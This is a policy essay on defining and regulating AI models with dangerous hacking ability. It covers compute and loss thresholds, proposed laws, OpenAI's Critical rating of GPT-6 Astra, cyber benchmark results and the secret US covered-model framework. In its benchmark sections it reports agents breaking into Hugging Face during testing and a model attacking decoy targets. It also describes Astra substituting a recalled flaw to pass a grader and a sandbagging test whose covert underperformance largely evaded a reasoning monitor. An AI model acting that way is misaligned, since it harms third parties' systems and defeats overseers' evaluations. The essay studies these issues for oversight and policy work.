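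How much this matters for hacking depends on which models are below the threshold, and Kaplan did not name them. Nesov noted that "most" allows for Mythos and Fable having used more compute than that. He thought the models below 10²⁶ were probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5. If he is right, California's threshold is close to the line Anthropic drew in April, but it would not cover Opus 4.7 and perhaps Opus 5, which both have considerable hacking skill. If Mythos and Fable are also below the threshold, it would not cover any of the Claude models that prompted the restrictions of 2026.

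Even an accurate count could not separate Fable 5 from Mythos 5, since they share one underlying model and therefore the same training compute.

The loss of information may be small for now, because Anthropic published a long system card for Opus 5 whether or not the law required one. The gap would matter more if another developer wanted to disclose less or if Anthropic changed its policy.

As training methods improve, developers will also need less compute to build a model of a given strength. Nesov guessed that methods introduced in 2026 make compute about three times as effective. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is also a guess, a developer using the new methods could match it with 10²⁶. SB 53 covers only models that used more than 10²⁶, so the new model would be right at the law's threshold. Nesov still favoured compute limits, because even with the better methods, a model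 as strong as Fable 5 would need a very large training run. But backslashN feared that groups with too little compute to attract monitoring would soon be able to build dangerous models.

### Compute as a first filter

These problems are serious for a rule that uses compute to decide which models the public may have, but less serious for one that uses it to decide which models somebody must examine. Compute is still scarce and expensive, and Kaplan himself called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A compute threshold can exempt thousands of small models that nobody has reason to fear, without a hacking test for each one.

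A first filter should have a low threshold, because a dangerous model below it gets no further examination. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would catch a model like the one in Nesov's revised estimate, which puts training compute at about seven times that level. It would also catch many harmless models, but for their developers this would mostly mean more testing and paperwork.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a filter of this kind in June, in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Its rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test is needed because a well-funded new company can build a powerful model before it has sold anything. Anthropic acknowledged that dangerous models may eventually need less compute, and that a threshold based on capabilities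 might then make sense. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that developers above the threshold should have to submit their models to independent evaluation, and that the government should have legal authority to block or deter the deployment of models that pose severe risks.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in where such a line is drawn. Its proposal would cover Anthropic's large competitors but not a small company with an efficient and dangerous model. It would also hold Anthropic to stricter rules than California's, with a lower compute threshold and the possibility of a blocked release. The case for keeping company size in the rule is mainly practical, since large firms can afford the testing and build most frontier models. But size has no direct connection with hacking, and a small firm's open-weight model can reach as many attackers as a large firm's product.

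### Limits on general capability

A regulator could instead measure general capability. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from text, and loss measures how poorly it predicts that text, so a lower loss means a better model. Under his proposal, a laboratory would have to reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour before passing each limit.

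Kaplan replied that loss was an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives his examples, which use Anthropic's own loss figures. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149.

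The two measures can also diverge in the other direction. Radar Digital cites METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of its models' capabilities have not accelerated as much. Researchers disagree about why. Comparisons between the companies are rough because each measures loss on its own data.

A limit on loss would be a poor guide to hacking ability in particular, because reinforcement learning builds much of the coding skill and persistence that hacking requires. Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might bring safety problems of its own. A compute count that covers all stages of training, as California's does, at least includes the compute used for reinforcement learning.

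Pachocki and Kaplan were concerned less with hacking than with keeping AI development slow enough to oversee. Kaplan was especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human supervision. Anthropic proposed replacing a single measure with a combination of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI it does itself. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. A regulator would learn much more from this than from a compute count, but would lose most of the simplicity that attracted lawmakers to indirect criteria.

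### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have tried to define dangerous AI by its traits. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), but it has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says superintelligence includes any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

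The bill also covers systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that could lead to superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six, whether for public release or for use inside a company. Criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

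Reason mainly objects that this would outlaw models already in use. Its best evidence is that Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, said when they introduced it that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their account, current models already have at least two of the forbidden traits.

The objection is convincing, judging by the wording that Reason describes. Most AI research involves writing and testing software, so a good coding assistant speeds it up, and the bill treats automation as sufficient by itself, with no minimum amount. The hacking trait has a similar problem, since many models on general sale can break into a weakly protected test system. Such a list would forbid most capable models, so it would not separate everyday models from restricted ones.

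The sponsors' statements suggest that they would accept much of this. They cited the abilities of current models as a reason to act. Their bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks. An everyday model might therefore return to the market after losing its hacking skill. Anthropic tried something similar with Opus 4.7, but the model could still solve expert hacking tasks, so an agency that insisted on complete removal might approve very few good coding models.

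Casar has since spoken of a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought might win Republican support. But when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the original bill. Reason notes that the original bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. A narrower bill would need a definition that distinguishes an AI system running its own research programme from an engineer using a coding assistant, and the first precursor trait does not make that distinction.

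### China's draft export list

China's proposed export controls depend on where a model runs. The government proposed them on 16 October for 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would control the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

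The controls would apply to a foreign company that wanted to run a restricted Chinese model on its own servers, but the company could get the same answers by sending its requests to a server in China. The developer could then still supervise how people use the model, which would help guard against hacking. The American order of June went further and barred foreign nationals from any use of the two models it covered.

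The draft does little to control downloaded copies of models, which are the hardest to supervise. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. People abroad could keep using the Chinese open-weight models they have already downloaded, and developers could export new ones under the simplified licensing.

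## Lines drawn by measured hacking ability

A developer can also test a finished model's hacking ability directly. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules for models that might cause severe harm. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on the compute thresholds that appear in law, although OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* uses them.

Testers may ask a model to solve an isolated challenge, find flaws in software, turn a flaw into an exploit, or carry out a whole attack. The most complete recent results are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze that collects many of the scores, notes that OpenAI measured the highest ones without its production safeguards.

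### Isolated challenges

Scores on isolated challenges, such as capture-the-flag tasks, leave little room for dispute because the model either retrieves the hidden text or fails. A high score shows that the model has mastered particular techniques, but not that it could pick a target or combine techniques into an attack, because whoever wrote the task has already done most of the planning.

Many of these tests are now saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish between them. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent three months later. OpenAI had used an internal capture-the-flag set and another test, CVE-Bench, to decide whether a model belonged in its second-highest risk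 category, but it had retired both because they were saturated by the time of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Models still struggle with some hacking skills. The security firm Irregular tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 22 isolated challenges. Astra succeeded on every attempt at simulated network attacks and vulnerability research, but it succeeded at evasion only 52 per cent of the time, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. This weakness could matter a good deal in real attacks, where an intruder has to avoid detection.

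### Finding known and unknown flaws

A search for vulnerabilities is easiest to score when the tester already knows the flaws. SEC-bench Pro contains 183 confirmed flaws in V8 and SpiderMonkey, which run web pages' code in Chrome and Firefox. The model must produce an input that triggers the right flaw. The public grading program runs that input on the vulnerable version, a version with the flaw patched and the latest version, and compares the results.

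OpenAI found that this grader could not reliably trace a crash to the right source files, which limited how high any model could score, so it had a second AI agent audit each solution. According to noze, Astra scored 85.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 79.1 per cent. A high score shows that a model can find the kinds of flaw that people have found before, but because the flaws are public, the model's training data may have included descriptions of some of them.

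Irregular's FrontierCyber gives the model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and a goal that the tester can verify, such as running code on a database server. The challenges have no planted flaws or prescribed routes. To reach the goal, the model may need to discover a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database system, a common browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device.

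Failures on such a test are hard to interpret, since nobody knows whether an unsolved target has a flaw that anyone could find. The difficulty ratings are also only human predictions, which seem to be a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for a model. Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges that Irregular had rated Hard but only 30 per cent of those rated Medium. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

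### Writing exploits

ExploitBench, the set of 41 V8 flaws on which Kimi K3 did badly, gives the model flaws that have already been found. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description, the patch, working copies of the program before and after the repair, and debugging tools, but no example of an input that triggers the flaw. This resembles the position of an attacker who reads a newly published patch and tries to attack machines that do not have it yet.

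A grading program checks for 16 milestones, the last of which is running arbitrary code. The model gets five attempts at each flaw. Its score for flaw *i* is:

sᵢ = 1, if any attempt runs arbitrary code

sᵢ = mᵢ / 16, otherwise

Here mᵢ is the number of different milestones that the model reached across all five attempts. The overall score is the average of sᵢ over the 41 flaws. A model that reached eight milestones on every flaw would score 50 per cent without completing an exploit.

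Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. OpenAI suspects that the model's exposure to old vulnerabilities inflated the result. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw from the following year and used that one to run its code, and the grader gave it full marks. The substitute would have been just as dangerous to someone with an unpatched browser, but the test was supposed to measure whether Astra could work out an exploit for a flaw it had just been shown.

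OpenAI then assembled a newer set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, reports that Astra succeeded nearly 40 per cent of the time using about 75,000 tokens, against about 12 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol using nearly 140,000. The fall from 100 per cent cannot be attributed to contamination alone, because the original score includes partial credit and the best of five attempts, while the newer figure counts only full success. During the test Astra also discovered two zero-days, which it could not have memorised, and used them in an exploit chain.

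Scores on ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into exploits, are still well below the maximum. noze lists 42.4 per cent for Astra, about 30 per cent for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and 22 per cent for Opus 5.

The tests themselves can also be dangerous. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later built decoy targets around the hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack its surroundings instead of doing the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of trials and Astra in none. These figures measure a model's inclination to break the rules, which a capability score does not measure.

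### Whole attacks and expert judgement

Testers score a model on a cyber range by how many steps it completes or how many of its attempts reach the end. A high score is evidence that the model can plan and persist as well as use hacking techniques. However, the AI Security Institute's ranges have no defenders, and models have now solved even the hardest one.

Astra's results were less extreme on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a similar test with ten long scenarios. It succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed often, but it completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so a count of solved scenarios has almost no room left to show improvement.

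OpenAI also had its own experts direct Astra to attack a browser and an operating system with strong protections. Astra built a chain of exploits that took over the host computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in the operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control. Unlike the FrontierCyber browser test, in which Irregular had switched off the sandbox, OpenAI's test included a sandbox that Astra had to escape.

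Irregular, however, found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings may be right, since the testers used different targets and may define "hardened" differently. That word also appears in the definitions OpenAI uses to classify its models.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking ability. A model reaches the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations "against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

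A model is Critical if, with tools but without human intervention, it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world ...". It is also Critical if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

A High rating requires safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases the model outside the company. It also requires stronger security and, before staff use the model on a large scale, protection against the model acting on its own. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. An internal group recommends what to do, company leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

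Neither definition contains a number, so no score on ExploitBench makes a model Critical, and someone has to judge how many systems are "many". A forum post from the time of the revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold vague and objected to the word "automating", since a model might help human hackers enormously before it automated anything. It also described the Critical threshold as sounding "extremely high", though OpenAI put a model above that threshold less than a year and a half after adopting the wording.

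OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026, and it later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It confirmed the rating, its first at that level, on 1 September and released the model two days later.

Meanwhile, OpenAI slowed its work. It paused any activity with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. The monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which the company attributed to the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. OpenAI held back its largest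 planned training run for longer, until 28 August.

The Critical rating therefore did not keep Astra from the public. Ordinary customers received the model with its hacking help restricted, while a small group of testers, and later approved defenders, could use more of that help. Anthropic was stricter in April, when it gave only chosen partners access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's thresholds determine how strong a model's safeguards must be. A model that crosses the highest threshold can still go on general sale if OpenAI judges its safeguards sufficient.

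There is strong public evidence that the model can develop the exploits required for the Critical rating, but weaker evidence that it can do so against "many" hardened targets, as the definition requires. OpenAI describes success against one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. Irregular reports zero-days in other products but no success against fully hardened targets. If OpenAI applied its definition too loosely, it erred on the side of caution, because the rating brought delays and extra costs.

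OpenAI made this decision using the 2025 definitions, although it was already replacing parts of the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the planned revision in August. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers document a structured argument about risk before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said a framework to codify this practice was still being prepared. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and again before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Structured arguments about risk may become more useful than the thresholds, because OpenAI has no level above Critical for a stronger successor to Astra.

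### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has a threshold for hacking. A model reaches it by helping enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. This threshold is based on uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what attackers can already do, whereas OpenAI's definitions describe what the model can do.

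The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no formal threshold for hacking and listed cyber operations only as a capability to investigate. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the term Mythos-class, which compares models with one reference model, Mythos Preview. Such a comparison remains usable after models reach top scores on a particular test, but it is unclear how to classify a model that matches Mythos Preview in one skill and not in another. For example, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but fell well short at exploiting them.

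### What testers can miss

A hacking score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, as OpenAI acknowledges, because different prompts, longer runs or another harness might bring out more. Outside testers often have little chance to look for that extra ability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier companies commonly give them days rather than weeks, and let them see a model's answers but not its inner workings. Two outside groups, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

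Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with wider access to models would miss or overestimate fewer dangerous abilities, because they could repeat and correct their tests. They propose three levels of access. The highest would let testers examine a model's internal calculations and train it further, and would apply to models whose abilities have jumped or whose release depends on the results. Such access would also make theft and leaks more likely, but Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage this risk with precautions common in other industries.

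A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and both lowered their accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told them to hide this, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it tends to do this unprompted.

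The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified American standard and decides which models meet it.

### Nine planted flaws and a very small model

Every test described so far runs a model inside a harness, so part of the score may be due to the harness. Riegler and colleagues tried to separate the model's contribution from the harness's, using a model of 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. They wrote a C program of about 550 lines and planted nine vulnerabilities in it, each of a different type. They also included safe uses of risky functions to mislead tools that only search for suspicious words.

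In their full system, several copies of the model, each with its own role, first examined the source code using hand-written search patterns, and another component cleaned up their labels. The system then ran the program on large numbers of unusual inputs, a method called fuzzing, while a standard tool checked for memory errors. The researchers had written many of the starting inputs by hand, and the model generated variations on them.

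This system found all nine vulnerabilities in about four minutes. The researchers then removed the hand-written patterns, the starting inputs and the label correction, and ran the same model on the same program. The inputs it produced triggered none of the nine, and some were placeholder text. By a more lenient measure, which counted a vulnerability as found if the model pointed to the right line of code, it found two, and it correctly named the type of only one of those.

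The conventional parts of the system accounted for seven of the nine, and the one finding the researchers credited to the model duplicated another component's earlier finding. Reporting that "an AI model found nine out of nine" would therefore have been badly misleading.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion about small models than its headline figure suggests. Ordinary software tools did almost all the work, so it does not show that a good harness can turn a tiny model into a skilled hacker. The target was also artificial, and the researchers revised their system over five versions while testing it on the same nine flaws. An early version scored a false 100 per cent because it read the answers from comments in the code. Riegler and colleagues accept that the score of nine out of nine is weak evidence of how the system would perform on other software. They rely instead on the difference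 between the two set-ups, because adjusting the harness could not have improved the unaided model. They tested only one size of model, so they do not claim that harnesses matter more than models.

### AgentFlow

AgentFlow, a larger project, comes closer to showing whether the harness also matters for strong models. It represents a harness as a program that connects several agents, and a second program repeatedly proposes changes and tests the results. Riegler and colleagues report that publicly ranked harnesses using the same model completed between 20 and 80 per cent of a set of 89 tasks.

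The fourfold range may not apply to exploits, because the 89 tasks test command-line work rather than hacking. The range also runs from the worst harness to the best on a public ranking. A competent tester would probably not pick the worst, so the gap between two serious evaluations should normally be smaller.

In its other result, which concerns hacking directly, AgentFlow used an open-weight model to find ten zero-days in a production browser, and the vendor confirmed all of them. Two were critical flaws that allowed an escape from the sandbox. The search used 192 graphics processors for seven days, or 32,256 processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, it would cost about $65,000, which a criminal group could afford but a casual attacker probably would not spend. The result covers only one combination of model, harness and budget, so it does not show how much of the success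 came from the harness. Measuring that would require testing the same model with an ordinary harness and the same budget.

Riegler and colleagues argue that if ability depends on the whole system, then whoever builds the harness should have a duty to assess it. European law does not clearly cover harness builders. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Building a harness uses no training compute. The researchers want the duty to apply to companies, testers and buyers who publish ability scores or rely on them. They do not expect attackers to comply.

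### One model on both sides of a threshold

Suppose a regulator restricts any model that has at least a 50 per cent chance of producing a working exploit for a typical new browser flaw. The model under test succeeds in 12 per cent of attempts and uses 140,000 tokens each time, roughly the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol on the newer V8 flaws. If p is the chance of success in one attempt, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

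P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose also that a better harness doubles the success rate to 24 per cent without using more tokens. This gain is much smaller than the widest gap in AgentFlow's comparison.

| Harness | Attempts | Token budget | Chance of at least one success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 140,000 | 12% | Below threshold |
| Ordinary | 5 | 700,000 | 47% | Below threshold |
| Ordinary | 6 | 840,000 | 54% | Above threshold |
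| Better | 1 | 140,000 | 24% | Below threshold |
| Better | 2 | 280,000 | 42% | Below threshold |
| Better | 3 | 420,000 | 56% | Above threshold |

The model's parameters are the same in every row. With the ordinary harness and a budget of 420,000 tokens, the model can make three attempts and has a 32 per cent chance of success, so the regulator would not restrict it. With the better harness and the same budget, the model crosses the regulator's threshold.

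In practice, extra attempts often help less than this formula predicts, because a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same tasks. SRE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. According to noze, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 96 per cent within four.

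How many attempts a test should allow depends on the attack. Someone writing an exploit on their own computer can try many times and keep the version that works, so the best of many attempts is a fair measure. An intruder in a defended network may set off an alarm at the first mistake, so the success rate of a single attempt matters more. A regulator who sets a numerical threshold therefore has to specify the harness, the number of attempts and the budget along with the score. OpenAI describes its thresholds in words, which avoids false precision but leaves the same choices to the company's testers.

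### Whether restricting a model still buys time

Supporters of restrictions can accept all of this and still want to withhold the strongest models. Even if a harness contributes a great deal, an attacker without the best model is less capable, and defenders can use the delay to repair their software. Riegler and colleagues agree that restrictions give defenders time, and call them necessary but not sufficient. They add that a developer can never be sure what its model will be able to do in someone else's harness, which is a good reason for caution before release.

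They doubt that the delay is long. GPT-5.5 reached a similar level on the same tests within weeks of Mythos Preview's results. They think restricting one model delays particular exploits against particular products, but does much less to keep the general level of hacking ability from attackers.

That evidence mainly shows the weakness of restricting only one company's model. GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, and OpenAI could have limited access to it as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Restricting every closed model with that level of hacking ability might have worked for longer, at least until an open-weight model matched them.

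There is also a dispute about which attackers a restriction would stop. The small model found almost nothing without a harness, and building the harness took months of work and specialist knowledge, which suggests that someone with little expertise depends heavily on having a strong model. Riegler and colleagues reply that policymakers worry most about state-backed groups and organised criminals, who can build good harnesses, and that anyone can reuse a harness once it is published. They offer no measurements of what such groups can build. Even a well-equipped group would presumably get more from its harness with a stronger model, but their experiment used only one model, so it does not show how much more.

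## The American category of "covered frontier model"

The US government has its own hacking threshold, but it keeps the test and the passing mark secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which uses the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose hacking ability passes the threshold. Under the order, the government asks developers to let it examine such models before release. The order does not define the category any further, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted for members of Congress in July.

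### From the benchmark to the trusted partners

The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to design the scheme. They are the Treasury, the Department of War (the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security. The second acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects classified networks. The third acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend theirs. The scheme has four steps:

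1. The departments develop a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and set the threshold for designating a model as covered.
2. The director of the NSA makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model that it is still developing.
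3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get early access partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's phrase "such a determination" could mean that the NSA director sets the threshold, decides whether a particular model crosses it, or does both. The Federation of American Scientists assumes the director does both, so it objects that one official sets the standard and also applies it.

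The Commerce Department has a smaller role than its experience would suggest. Its testing centre, CAISI, has measured models' hacking ability, sometimes jointly with the AI Security Institute. The order requires the other departments to consult Commerce only about the design of the scheme, and does not list it among those the NSA director consults about a determination. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the order. Those reports would have given outsiders something to compare with the NSA's secret results.

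In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, although press accounts often describe them as a review before public release. The order sets no length for the stage when only partners have the model. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 October, the government could examine it from 1 September, but the public might get it two weeks or six months after the partners.

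Designation also has few stated consequences. OpenAI's own rules require particular safeguards when it rates a model Critical, but the order requires none for a covered model and does not specify what happens if the government's testers are alarmed by what they find. As written, it would allow a developer to complete the review and put the model on general sale. The order even directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

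The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

President Trump had declined to sign an earlier draft in May because he thought it too regulatory. The leaked draft was almost the same as the final order, except that it gave the government 90 days with a model instead of 30. Thirty days is still longer than outside testers usually get, since companies commonly give them only days. But searching for new flaws can be slow, and the Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify the risks.

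The Congressional Research Service said the scheme might also miss dangerous models because major developers could decline to take part or officials could draw the criteria too narrowly. It noted drawbacks for developers that do take part, since officials may ask probing questions about a model's architecture and training data, and a government store of sensitive details about the strongest models would itself attract hackers.

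### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official did not say what was in it. On 4 August, White House staff went over it with selected companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that these included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that those present had agreed to the arrangement. Three people familiar with the discussions said the White House did not plan to publish the document, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The White House declined to comment.

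Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop*, which relied on unnamed people briefed on the meetings. They said a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Nolan heard the same from a person familiar with the briefing, who may have been one of Axios' sources.

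The order's definition counts only hacking ability, while this one could also cover other national security risks, such as help with biological weapons. "State-of-the-art" is also a relative standard that moves whenever a better model appears. Claude Mythos Preview was the strongest known hacking model in April, but later models have overtaken it. Its hacking ability has not declined, so it would still pass a fixed threshold, but it might no longer count as state of the art. The people who spoke to Axios may have been summarising a longer definition that resolves this. If not, the NSA's benchmark and the framework could classify the same model differently.

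The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. It may also leave out less capable models. Semafor cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top-tier products and exempt lower-cost software, which would spare most of the models people use for email and routine programming. It is less clear whether the vetting would cover a model such as Opus 5, an everyday product with considerable hacking skill.

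According to Axios' sources, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review. The sources also said "employees" would have limited access to the models during the 30 days. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testers would then examine nearly the same product that customers will get, so their results would stay current longer than results from an unfinished version. But a company about to launch a product has little time to fix what the testers find, and strong commercial reasons not to wait. The order allows earlier contact by letting developers ask about models still under development.

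### September and October

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a month after the White House meetings. According to The Next Web (2026), the government looked at the model before its release, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said officials had not identified anything the company needed to change. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical under its own rules, but neither that rating nor the government's look at the model shows whether the NSA director designated it as a covered frontier model. No designation of any model is publicly known.

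By then Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had gone to court over the secrecy. It had made four requests under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, and for similar records about a government clearinghouse for software flaws. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed on 1 September, stated that after three weeks the group had received no records. Only one office had addressed the substance of the requests, and it said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group asked the court to order the agencies to hand over, by the end of September, all records they could not lawfully withhold.

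It mainly argued that the matter was urgent because Congress, California's legislature, investors and independent evaluators would soon make decisions that the records could inform. It added that the framework appears to be unclassified, since the order classifies only the benchmarking and the government has shown the framework to private companies. That reading fits the order's text well. Even so, the government might not release all of it, because the Freedom of Information Act also exempts some unclassified material, such as confidential business information.

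On 9 September more than 25 organisations wrote to Trump to ask him to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They accepted that the government may have good reason to withhold some parts. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen.

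Three weeks later the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a separate agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. As Duball describes it, the agreement concerns how companies supervise their own models and does not explain which models count as covered.

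In mid-October Conner listed basic questions that were still unanswered because of the secrecy: which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would affect the AI Security Institute's tests of American models.

### Voluntary on paper

The order includes a clause in which the White House disclaims any mandatory requirement and so denies that it is licensing AI models. Officials still call the framework voluntary, and the order contains no penalty for a developer that stays out. At the September signing, Trump praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers.

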